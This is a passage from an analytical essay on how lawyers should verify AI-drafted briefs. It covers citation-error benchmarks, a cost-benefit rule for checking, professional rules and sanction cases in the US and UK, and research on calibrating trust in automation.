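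For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that fiduciaries (people who must act in another's interest) almost always have financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve. *Perconti* is a real case about using company money for personal benefit, but it doesn't say this. Checking that the case exists would not reveal the error, and the corrected brief no longer had quotation marks, so there was no quotation to check. Only someone who read the decision would notice the problem.

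According to Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. In November the court ordered him to pay $2,500.

The lawyer also has to check whether each case is still good law, since a later court may have overruled it or the legislature may have changed the statute it relied on. Commercial services called citators list the later decisions that mention a case and mark the ones that criticise or overrule it. The search takes minutes, but she must then read the marked decisions and judge whether they affect her point. CourtListener has no information on whether a case is still good law, so this check is difficult without a subscription.

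AI output on recent changes to statutes may need especially careful checking. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested AI models on Indian law and found that they did well on established contract principles and older cases but failed on newer legislation, such as the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act. The rate of high-confidence errors was as high as 31.7 per cent.

Finally, the lawyer has to check whether anything is missing. The other four checks start from something in the draft, but this one starts from a list of what the draft should contain. Suppose the draft passes the other checks because its twelve cases are all real, accurately quoted, correctly described and still good law, but it leaves out the other state's leading case. To find that case, she has to search the state's law herself, which is the work she wanted the tool to do.

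She already knows the leading cases in her own state, so this check takes her almost no effort there. It may take the most effort of the five checks in the other state.

She can take a shortcut by looking up the topic in a practice guide, seeing which decisions her twelve cases rely on, or paying a local lawyer to read the draft. Each repeats part of the research using an independent source. Reviewing the output alone might also reveal a gap. If she noticed that none of the twelve cases comes from the state's highest court, she would have a reason to look for a missing case, though she would still have to find it. Williams thinks that reviewing the output cannot reveal omissions even in principle, which is slightly too strong.

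*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) argues that verifying an answer isn't always easier than producing one. Some false claims, such as an invented citation, are easy to detect because they conflict with arithmetic or a well-indexed fact. Others take about as much expertise to detect as the correct answer takes to write, and a missing precedent in an unfamiliar area of law comes close to this.

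### Software that checks citations

Liu and her co-authors tested whether AI could do the checking. They took 1,000 excerpts from real appeal briefs and put errors into half of them. They added 300 statements by language models about what a case had decided, most of them wrong. Five models then looked for the errors in a test set of 390 excerpts. For each excerpt, a model could take up to 30 steps to look up citations, read opinions and search the web. The researchers also tested Claude Code, a commercial AI agent, using the model Opus 4.8.

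GPT-5 found the most errors, 84 per cent (Williams gives 83), but only 41 per cent of the passages it flagged contained errors. Claude Code found only 63 per cent of the errors, but 76 per cent of the passages it flagged contained errors.

The share of errors that each system found depended on the type of error:

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 94% |
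| Name and citation belong to different cases | 100% | 84% |
| Quotation altered | 95% | 72% |
| Case misdescribed | 83% | 66% |
| Wrong page number | 53% | 4% |

Apart from page numbers, the errors that are harder for a lawyer to check were also harder for the software. Page numbers are easy to check in a printed volume, but free databases often leave them out.

The perfect score on non-existent cases is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers made these citations by inventing series of law reports, while a language model is more likely to invent a case in a real series. The excerpts were also short, with a median of two citations each, yet GPT-5 ran out of steps on about 30 per cent of them. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations. Newer models would probably do better, but they still couldn't read a page number that isn't in their database.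 The test did not cover omissions.

False alarms may be a bigger problem in ordinary use if bad citations are rarer there than in the benchmark, where about a quarter of citations contained an error. Suppose a checker catches 84 per cent of bad citations and wrongly flags 20 per cent of good ones. If 25 out of 100 citations are bad, it gives 21 correct warnings and 15 false ones. If only four are bad, it gives about three correct warnings and 19 false ones.

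The lawyer can resolve most false alarms by opening the case. Errors the software misses are more dangerous. If she reads only the cases it flags, she is trusting the checker instead of the drafting tool. The software is more useful alongside her own reading. GPT-5 found more than ten mistakes by human lawyers in the original briefs, such as misspelled names and wrong page numbers.

### How much checking is worth paying for

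The lawyer can't check everything with equal care, so she needs some way to divide her time. A simple rule is that a check pays when

p × d × L > c

Here *p* is the chance that the draft contains the error, *d* is the chance that the check finds the error if it is there, *L* is the loss if the error reaches the court, and *c* is the cost of the check. Williams takes similar quantities from risk analysis, which describes a failure by how often it happens, how severe it is and how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm.

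Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a citation is invented, looking it up would catch an invented citation 95 per cent of the time, and filing one would cost the lawyer $20,000 in fines, lost work and damage to her reputation. The check is worth 0.02 × 0.95 × $20,000, or $380, so if it costs $15 of her time, she should do it.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the draft leaves out an important case, and fresh research would find the missing case 70 per cent of the time. If the omission would cause the same $20,000 loss, the research is worth 0.10 × 0.70 × $20,000, or $1,400. At $1,500, the research would cost slightly more than it is worth.

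These figures are invented. The rule applies only to optional checks, and she must do any check that a court or professional rule requires, whatever the result of the calculation. She should also include her client's losses in *L*, because the client could lose the case, and she would check too little if she counted only her own losses.

Whether to check the citations depends far less on *p* than whether to do the fresh research. The citation check would be worthwhile even if only one citation in 1,200 were invented, so she should do it whether she trusts the tool or not. The fresh research is worthwhile only if the chance of a missing case is above about 10.7 per cent, so she will skip it if she thinks the chance is 8 per cent and do it if she thinks it is 15 per cent.

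Without measured error rates, she has to estimate *p* herself, and her estimate depends largely on how much she trusts the tool. Verification therefore replaces trust when checking is easy, but when checking takes a lot of effort, her trust still helps determine whether she checks. Her trust also has the least support in those cases, because the 200 citations she checked provide almost no evidence about missing cases in another state.

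*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) uses a similar comparison to argue that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because courts have made it more expensive not to. Some clearly don't check, since Liu and colleagues identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, though many were by people without lawyers. This number doesn't show what share of lawyers check, because it leaves out AI-assisted filings that had no errors. But looking up the four invented citations in *Withers* would have cost about $60 at the price above, so busy lawyers may skip a check even when it is cheap and clearly worthwhile.

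### Measured error rates

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of commercial legal research tools, is now dated. It covered products on sale in 2024. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, a summary of the preprint, the researchers wrote more than 200 open-ended legal questions and registered them before running the test. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave incorrect information more than 17 per cent of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research more than 34 per cent. The general-purpose model GPT-4 did worse, at 43 per cent according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). A later LLRX article (2026) advises caution in applying the results because the products have since changed.

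Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25 per cent of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were invented or had the wrong case name. That share fell to 1.23 per cent for the best GPT-4o model in 2024, then rose to 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check. These were general-purpose models, so a tool that searches a legal database might do much better.

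Williams also describes a study in which law professors compared AI answers about contract law with answers from other professors and generally preferred the AI's. This suggests that the AI's answers were good, but the professors were choosing what would help students most, so their preferences don't show how often the AI was wrong.

The lawyer can't take *p* directly from any of these numbers. A wrong answer to a research question is different from an invented citation, and neither rate measures how often a draft leaves out a controlling case. This hardly matters for the citation check, which is worth doing whether *p* is 1 per cent or 7 per cent. But to decide whether to do fresh research, she needs a figure that these studies don't report.

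### Why document review was easier to measure

Lawyers already have good estimates of the error rates for one kind of automation, the software that sorts documents in large lawsuits. Each side may have to search millions of emails and files for the relevant ones. Courts have accepted the use of this software, known as technology-assisted review, for more than a decade because lawyers can measure how well it works.

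Suppose the software sorts 100,000 documents. It keeps 20,000, of which 9,000 turn out to be relevant, and rejects 80,000. Reviewers read a random sample of 400 rejected documents and find that four, or 1 per cent, are relevant. They can estimate that the software missed about 800 relevant documents and so found 9,000 of the 9,800 relevant documents, or 92 per cent. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be from about 80 to 98 per cent. Reviewers can narrow that range by reading a larger sample.

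Williams gives three reasons this works. The software sorts a fixed set of documents, people can establish the right answer for a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate, so a court can accept a search that misses a few documents.

A drafted motion differs in each respect. The lawyer has no fixed set of rejected cases to sample to see what the tool missed. Working out the right answer may take as much work as writing the motion. And a court that accepts a search that misses 5 per cent of relevant emails won't accept a brief in which 5 per cent of the cited cases are invented.

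Researchers can measure how often a tool fails over many motions, as Williams assumes when he proposes published failure rates. His conclusion that statistical methods don't apply to a generated document is true only of a single motion. Researchers could ask the tool for 500 contract motions in one state and count the invented citations. To count omissions, they could have experts in that state list the cases each motion ought to cite. This would be expensive, but they would have to do it only once for each version of the tool, while every lawyer who checks for omissions has to repeat the research. The resulting failure rate would give the lawyer a much better *p* for that kind of motion, but she couldn't use it to determine whether her particular draft was complete.

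### Whether checking uses up the time saved

If a careful lawyer has to check everything, the tool may not save her any time. Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that any efficiency gain from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to verify its output by hand, so AI's net value to lawyers is often negligible. In a short article of the same title about the paper, Austin (2026) expresses this as a formula in which the net value of AI equals efficiency gains minus verification costs.

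The formula is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that the two amounts are about equal, which Yuvaraj calls a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). He bases this hypothesis on the claims that models don't understand whether what they write is true, that users can't see how a model reached its answer, and that lawyers must stand by the accuracy of everything they produce. He also thinks mistakes do more harm to clients as lawyers trust AI more. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) adds that verification takes little effort for low-stakes tasks and a lot for core legal work.

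A practising lawyer argues in Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* that there is no paradox, because lawyers have always had to verify memos from junior colleagues and drafts from partners. The lawyer says that editing a reasonable first draft, even with verification, is faster than starting from scratch. The article adds that some litigators never read the cases they cite, that people make mistakes too, and that Yuvaraj relies on old studies and on general-purpose tools that nobody should use for legal research.

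One reader disagreed, saying that checking AI output is a different job. A lawyer who finds cases by ordinary research doesn't have to spend time confirming they exist. The reader also pointed out that databases can be incomplete, and that checking for what AI leaves out is as much of a burden as checking what it includes.

An invented example suggests when each side is right. Suppose a motion takes the lawyer twelve hours by hand: five to find cases, three to read them and four to write. In her own state, where she would notice a missing case, she can use the tool and spend only three hours reading the cases and two editing the draft, which saves seven hours. In the other state, she also needs the five hours of searching to learn what the draft left out, so she saves only two.

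The critic is right about the reading, which the lawyer would have to do anyway. But Yuvaraj's hypothesis is nearly true when checking for omissions means repeating the research. Then the tool mostly saves her writing time, and it is least useful for the research she most wanted help with.

Neither side offers measured times. Slaw's critic complains that Yuvaraj has no time-and-motion data, then cites a study of firms that use these tools but gives no hours from it. Williams reports a 2026 survey in which 83 per cent of in-house legal leaders could not measure whether their spending on AI was working. The consultants in the Boston Consulting Group experiment worked faster on suitable tasks, but they weren't writing legal documents and didn't have to confirm every source. A useful study would time lawyers from the assignment to a filing they were willing to sign, with and without AI, and have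 experts count the errors left in both sets of filings.

### What to do when checking is expensive

Williams lists five things a lawyer can do when verification is costly:

1. Decline the task.
2. Do it without the tool.
3. Divide the task, and use the tool only for parts where she knows its reliability and can verify the output.
4. Use the tool and verify everything, even if this means redoing the work.
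5. Verify what she can, accept the remaining risk and certify the filing.

He thinks the professional duties allow all of these, though some could still leave her liable if something goes wrong. The duties don't allow her to rely on the tool without any verification or review.

She may be unable to decline the work once she has taken the case, although she could hand this motion to a lawyer from the other state. If she works without the tool, she avoids its errors but can still make her own, and she might miss the leading case if she researches unfamiliar law in a hurry.

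Dividing the task looks best for her. She could find the controlling cases herself, using a practice guide and a citator, and then have the tool draft an argument from only those cases. Most of the remaining errors would be errors of commission, which she can catch by comparing the draft with opinions she has already read. She would lose some of the time the tool might have saved, but she would do the research while she could still change the argument, instead of searching for missing cases at the end. She has no measured error rate for the drafting either, so this doesn't fully meet Williams's condition, but the condition matters less when she can easily check the output.

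Checking a whole draft is safe but takes a lot of work, so lawyers will be tempted to check only part of it and accept the rest. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, model what passing a partial check shows about the whole document. With the same amount of checking, a pass is weaker evidence for a longer document, and it is especially weak when errors are rare.

A simplified calculation shows why checking a fixed number of statements gives less assurance in a longer draft. Suppose each statement has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and the lawyer checks ten statements perfectly and finds no errors. If the draft has 20 statements, there is an 82 per cent chance that the other ten are all correct. If it has 100, there is a 16 per cent chance that the other 90 are all correct. To be 90 per cent sure that the longer draft has no errors, she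 would have to check 95 of its 100 statements.

She can do better by checking the statements that matter most to her argument, but she will still file some that she hasn't checked. According to Williams, certifying the filing means she takes personal responsibility for the whole document, including the parts she took on trust, but it doesn't mean that her reliance on the tool was appropriate.

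## What the rules require of lawyers who use AI

The lawyer's duties begin when she decides whether to take on a motion under another state's law, before she checks or certifies anything. Every US state requires lawyers to be competent, and most states model their rules on those of the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national organisation of lawyers. These rules allow her to take on unfamiliar work. Under the official comment on Massachusetts's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 1.1*, a lawyer can represent a client adequately even in a "wholly novel field" after "necessary study", or by working with a lawyer already competent in it. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 1.1 Competence* offers the same choices, but warns lawyers against jumping into an area they don't know as a favour to a friend or relative, partly because their malpractice insurance probably won't cover it.

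An AI tool can help her study by finding cases, but a draft she can't evaluate doesn't make her competent. In *Withers*, court rules required the out-of-state lawyers to work with local ones. If a court in her own state hears this case and applies the other state's law only because the contract specifies it, nobody will require her to find a lawyer from the other state, so she must judge for herself whether study is enough.

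### Formal Opinion 512

In July 2024 the ABA published Formal Opinion 512, which explains how the existing rules apply to generative AI. It is influential advice, but what binds a lawyer depends on each state's own rules and courts.

Under the opinion, as Williams summarises it, lawyers should have a reasonable understanding of a tool's "capabilities and limitations", and may "draw on the expertise of others" to get it. They should also verify the tool's output, but the opinion sets no fixed amount of checking because the right amount depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer needs to check very little if she asks AI to suggest headings for a memo, but a lot if she asks it for the legal authorities in a motion.

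The opinion allows less checking when experience with a tool gives a lawyer a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". In one of its examples, a lawyer wants AI to summarize a large set of contracts. If she has already read a smaller subset herself and found the summaries accurate, she doesn't necessarily have to read the rest.

### New York's Part 161

New York's courts adopted a rule on AI, 22 NYCRR Part 161, in March 2026, effective 1 June. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) contains the full text. The rule is short and permissive, and states as policy that courts should not prohibit lawyers and parties from using AI to prepare their papers or require them to disclose that they did.

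The detailed duties are in a model rule that each judge may adopt. The New York State Bar Association's *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System* (2026) presents these duties as if they applied in every New York court, although it notes that judges can write their own rules or add none. Even where a judge adds none, older rules forbid false statements of fact and frivolous arguments.

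Under the model rule, anyone who uses AI must understand the tool's capabilities and limitations, review the filing carefully, and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Signing the filing certifies that the signer did this review and that nothing in the filing is fabricated. A lawyer who checks carefully but misses one invented case has therefore certified something false, though the judge can decide whether to punish her. The federal courts' Rule 11 is more forgiving as written. *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma, explains that a signature under Rule 11 certifies a "reasonable inquiry under the circumstances".

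The model rule does not mention errors of omission. A separate professional rule requires lawyers to tell the court about controlling decisions against their client that the other side has not mentioned, but only those they know about. The lawyer doesn't know the other state's leading case, so she could leave it out without breaking either rule. She might still fall short of the general duty of competence, but that duty doesn't specify how hard she must look.

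Some other rules address the same errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a southern state's amended court rules, which require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* analyses A.8546, a bill that would change New York's position on disclosure by requiring an affidavit with any court paper drafted with the help of generative AI.

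### England after Ayinde

The High Court in London set out English lawyers' duties in *Ayinde*, a June 2025 judgment that covered two cases. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's AI-assisted research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist.

The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's research. The court referred lawyers from both cases to their regulators. It decided that guidance alone was not enough, and told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to make sure their lawyers comply.

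These duties are close to the American ones, and the problem has continued in Britain too. By late October, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 confirmed or suspected UK cases in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). In November, Jacqueline So reported in *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (2026) that the European Court of Human Rights had banned a lawyer whose submission was full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes.

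### Mata v. Avianca and the cases since

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. Damien Charlotin describes the case in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about material that AI made up. Two lawyers represented a client who was suing an airline over an injury, and their research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions. One of them used ChatGPT instead, and their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

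The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, largely because they had defended the citations when they should have corrected them.

Charlotin had counted 2,334 cases when Robert (2026) interviewed him for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, published on 23 November. Eleven months earlier, Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712.

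The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The latest figures may rise. The total has grown by about 230 more than the sum of these figures, which suggests that Charlotin also finds older cases later. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

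The lawyer can't use this database to find out how often her tool makes mistakes, because the database includes only cases in which a court noticed and discussed the problem.

### When several lawyers sign

In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief that cited invented authorities. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

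Other courts have distinguished between breaking a rule and deserving a fine. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania imposed a monetary sanction on a New York lawyer who had drafted a faulty filing, but not on her local co-counsel. It required both to send the decision and their updated AI policies to local organisations. In a patent case against Overstock, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five lawyers who signed had violated Rule 11. It released one from further sanctions and punished the others in proportion to their roles.

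The court in *Withers* was harsher, fining and disqualifying local lawyers who had not checked the filings. A lawyer therefore can't assume that bringing in local counsel protects either of them. If the local lawyer only signs the filings, he has probably broken the rules too, and the lawyer who brought him in has learned nothing about the other state's law.

### Rules about conduct, not trust

The New York order never uses the word "trust". Williams finds that the state's other documents on AI mention trust only briefly, as something to support or protect, and that the documents imposing duties do not rely on it. He thinks this is understandable because "law regulates conduct, not attitudes."

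A lawyer can meet the model rule's review requirement by checking every citation, even if she trusts her tool completely. If she runs out of time and files the draft unchecked, she breaks the rule however much she distrusts the tool. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* describes a Connecticut lawyer who, as a judge warned him that an "eye-catching sanction" might be necessary, lamented that he had "trusted a tool". His trust may well explain why he didn't check, but it is not a defence.

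Courts consider some aspects of a lawyer's state of mind. The judges in *Mata* and *Withers* both found bad faith, which depends on what the lawyers knew and whether they were honest about it. For that finding, neither judge had to decide how much the lawyers trusted the tool.

These rules apply to the last step in Lee and See's chain from beliefs to behaviour. They may also affect earlier steps, since the threat of a sanction adds to the risk a lawyer sees in relying on AI. That could make her check its work more without changing her opinion of the tool.

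European law comes closer to regulating users' attitudes toward AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on those systems too much. The requirement covers some systems that help judges, but not ordinary research by a private lawyer.

### Williams's mapping

Williams argues that the duties on legal AI amount to a demand for appropriate reliance, and he matches each duty to a concept from research on automation:

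| Duty | Matching concept | What the lawyer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool's capabilities and limits | Calibration | How often it is right |
| Check in proportion to the tool and task | Functional specificity | Which tasks it does well and badly |
| Review before filing | The decision to rely | Whether to accept this particular output |

The first match is loose because calibration is about trust, while the duty is about what the lawyer understands. Williams deals with this by setting trust aside and asking only whether a lawyer's confidence matches the tool's performance. But confidence can match performance by luck. A lawyer who vaguely assumes that every computer program is right 95 per cent of the time is well calibrated if her tool happens to be that accurate, but she still doesn't understand its limits.

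Functional specificity is only part of what a lawyer needs for proportional checking. If she knows that a tool summarises cases well but misses recent statutes, she knows where errors are likely but not how much harm an error would do. She should check a summary more carefully if she plans to quote it to a judge than if she will only use it to decide what to read next.

The third match is the closest, because reviewing a draft means accepting or rejecting what it contains. But appropriate reliance requires keeping good output as well as rejecting bad output. Suppose a draft makes 90 correct statements and 10 wrong ones, and the lawyer keeps 72 of the correct statements (80 per cent) and removes 6 of the wrong ones (60 per cent). A court may sanction her for the four errors she missed, but it will probably never learn about the 18 correct statements she removed. The rules therefore discourage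 misuse much more than disuse. This could change if lawyers acquired a duty to use AI, a possibility that a New York State Bar Association task force raised in 2024.

### Whether good experience justifies less checking

The allowance in Opinion 512 is sensible when the new work resembles the old. In the opinion's example, the lawyer tests the tool on contracts from the same set as those she leaves unread, and the same tool summarises them all. The lawyer with the motion has found four errors in 200 citations, so she can reasonably expect an error rate of about 2 per cent in similar cases from her own state, as long as the vendor keeps the same model.

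It is not a good basis for checking less in another state. She could collect new evidence there, but one motion doesn't provide much. Even if the tool got 22 per cent of such citations wrong, she would find no errors among the twelve in her draft about one time in twenty. To rule out an error rate of 2 per cent or more by the same standard, she would need about 150 citations without an error.

A new model version creates a similar problem even for familiar work. Her results with the old version are still some evidence of how the new one will perform if the vendor made only a small change, but she may not know how large the change was. Until she has tested the new version, she would be wise to check its work as she did when she first got the tool.

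Good experience with a tool can be a reason to choose it for unfamiliar work, but it is a poor reason to skip checking that work. Where New York's model rule applies, the lawyer must ensure that every authority in her motion is real, however well the tool has done before.

### Procedure in place of evidence

Williams's main criticism is that courts and bar associations ask lawyers to match their use of AI to its reliability, but lack good figures for that reliability and offer procedures instead. He calls this a category error. Lawyers write policies, attend training and certify that they reviewed their filings, but they don't learn from any of this how often a tool leaves out a controlling case.

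Many of his examples come from New York documents. A training course teaches lawyers to ask whether a tool's error rate is known and acceptable. In its ethics guidelines, the state bar acknowledges that independent benchmarks are unavailable but still tells lawyers to vet tools for reliability. In its advice on access to justice, the bar directs legal aid organisations to set baselines for their own error rates. If every organisation did this separately, each would have a small set of results that nobody could compare with the others. The court system approves AI tools for its own staff, but approval means only that a tool is technically safe to use, not that it suits a particular legal task.

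Courts also order lawyers to adopt procedures as a remedy. In May 2026, a federal judge in Maine sanctioned a lawyer for filing unchecked AI citations. The judge ordered her to take a course on generative AI and create "clear procedures" at her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). But *Withers* showed that a lawyer can have both training and a firm policy and still file invented cases.

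The best reply to Williams is that courts can't wait for error rates before making someone responsible. Lawyers are filing AI-assisted papers now, and opposing parties shouldn't bear the cost of checking them. A lawyer is well placed to catch mistakes before they do harm, and she can refuse to use a tool she can't check. She doesn't need an error rate to know that she should look up each case. According to the American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the court in the New York case *Ader v. Ader* was mainly concerned that lawyers had failed to verify AI output, not that they had used AI.

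Charlotin's database gives this reply some support. In early May 2026, 40 of the 50 newest decisions it listed involved at least one invented case, an error a lawyer could usually have caught by looking up the case. But courts find invented cases more easily than omitted ones, so the database can't show that existing procedures are enough to catch omissions.

The reply works for citation checks but not for proportional checking. A lawyer can look up every case if a rule requires it. If a rule requires her to match her checking to the tool's reliability on the task at hand, she needs a number that she doesn't have and can't produce from a few motions. Williams wants computer scientists to help produce that number, and he doesn't want courts to suspend the duties in the meantime. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, shares his worry that human oversight can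 become a formality, but concludes that lawyers and courts should use these systems with strong restraint.

### People without lawyers

New York's model rule applies to any "attorney or party", so people who represent themselves make the same certification as lawyers. Rule 11 also covers them. They have no licence at stake and no professional duty of competence, but they can still lose their case.

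Many people who use AI without a lawyer have no other help. Williams cites an estimate that low-income Americans get too little or no help with 92 per cent of their civil legal problems. He also reports a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which software flagged about 1 per cent of the text as AI-generated in 2023 and about 18 per cent in 2026. Such software makes mistakes, but the increase is large. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes a 2024 case, *Rubio v. District of Columbia*, in which a man's complaint cited apparently invented cases. The federal judge warned him but acknowledged that AI "may be a valuable tool" for people without lawyers.

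Every area of law is unfamiliar to someone without legal training. She can type a citation into a free database, but she may not know that a failed search doesn't prove the case is fake. If the case exists, she may not be able to tell whether it supports her argument or is still good law. The lawyer with the out-of-state motion at least knows how to read a case and knows that there is probably a leading decision to look for.

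Judges seem to take this into account when they choose a penalty. Of the 50 decisions in Charlotin's list from early May 2026, 28 involved people representing themselves, and none of them was fined. Most received a warning or an order to explain themselves. The list shows monetary penalties for nine of the 18 lawyers in it, from $1,000 to $17,200.

Self-represented people who avoid a fine can still be harmed. A court in Arizona struck out one person's motion, and an appeal court in Iowa refused to consider another's arguments because they relied on invalid authorities. A ban on AI could also hurt people whose filings would be hard to follow without it. Williams notes that some judges find AI has made self-represented people's filings better organised without improving their arguments. He found no research on whether the people who file them can tell better organisation from better arguments.

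## Making trust follow reliability

Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. Simply aiming for less trust would be a mistake for the same reason. If a firm frightened its lawyers with stories about invented cases, they would probably accept fewer such cases, but they would also reject more good research.

### Advice for designers and trainers

According to Lee and See, designers should show users how the automation has performed and how its performance depended on the situation. Designers should also show intermediate results in a form users can follow, and explain what the automation is for. Trainers should teach people how reliable the automation is, how it works and how circumstances change what it can do.

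For the lawyer with the out-of-state motion, this would mean separate accuracy figures for each state and type of motion. Intermediate results might include the cases the tool found and rejected. If several of the rejected cases relied on a decision missing from her draft, she would have a reason to look it up.

Lee and See call their guidance tentative, but some older experiments support parts of it. Air traffic controllers trusted their decision aids more appropriately after training on how the aids' reliability varied with the situation. In a signal detection task, the brightness of each source showed how reliable it was, and participants gave more weight to the more reliable sources. For both methods, someone must first measure the reliability.

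Telling users where a tool fails does not necessarily make them abandon it. Lee and See report that people kept relying on faulty automation if they already knew about the fault. They also report that a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large but constant error. An operator can compensate for a constant error, for example when a pump always runs 10 per cent slow.

Early performance also has a lasting effect on trust. When automation starts badly and then improves, people still trust it less than they should, while trust holds up better when automation starts well and then gets worse. The lawyer first used her tool in her own state, where it did well, so she may trust it for too long elsewhere. A trainer could show her some failures in the first week, but that might put her off using the tool at all.

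Lee and See also want designers to carefully evaluate humanlike features, such as a voice that makes a computer seem like a conversational partner. Language models converse by default, so the designer of a legal tool has to decide how much of that conversational style to remove.

### A capable tool or an understandable one

Lee and See distinguish *trustworthy* automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, from *trustable* automation, which helps people judge how far to trust it. The two goals can conflict because the best performance sometimes requires algorithms that are very hard to understand. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable tool may sometimes be the better choice, but they don't settle how much good displays and training could reduce the conflict.

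Suppose a capable tool makes five errors in every 100 statements, scattered so unpredictably that its user catches only one in five, so four remain. A simpler tool makes 15 errors, but all of them concern recent statutes. Its user knows to check those and catches nine errors in ten, so one or two remain. The simpler tool therefore leads to a more accurate filing, although its user has more to correct.

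If the capable tool improves to one error in 100 statements, fewer than one error remains on average after the user's checks, even if the user is no better at catching them. Progress in AI can therefore make the tool that nobody understands the better choice, as long as its error rate is that low on the task at hand, but the lawyer does not know that rate for the other state.

She may also be able to use both kinds of tool, finding the cases with a keyword search and having the language model draft from them. A keyword search misses cases that use different words, but she knows this and can try synonyms.

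### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Many chatbots explain their answers and link to sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these features help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The 308 participants each answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers varied whether the answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

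| What came with the answer | Accepted it when right | Accepted it when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources alone reduced acceptance of wrong answers. Acceptance of right answers rose slightly, which could be chance, but sources clearly affected right and wrong answers differently.

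Most participants got this benefit without much checking. They opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source reached the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had sources but didn't open them. So in these cases, people who opened a source still usually gave the wrong answer, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate. Sources also made people more confident in their final answers when the model was wrong.

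People may check more when someone is watching. In an earlier part of the study, 16 participants talked through their reasoning as they worked and opened sources 64 per cent of the time.

Contradictions could also help people notice errors. Three of the twelve wrong explanations were self-contradictory. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it listed Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People accepted wrong answers with contradictory explanations 70 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for those with consistent explanations.

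The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so the three questions may have been easier to get right. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also make people reject right answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions, though this wouldn't help when a wrong answer doesn't contradict itself.

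The best display depends on how often the model is right and how harmful each kind of mistake is. On the study's figures, showing sources alone leads to more correct final answers than showing sources with an explanation if the model is right less than about 57 per cent of the time. Above that, adding the explanation is better because people reject fewer right answers. But if accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, sources alone are better until the model is right about 93 per cent of the time. These calculations assume that people would respond the same way to a more accurate model, which the experiment did not test.

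### Warnings, highlighting and hidden answers

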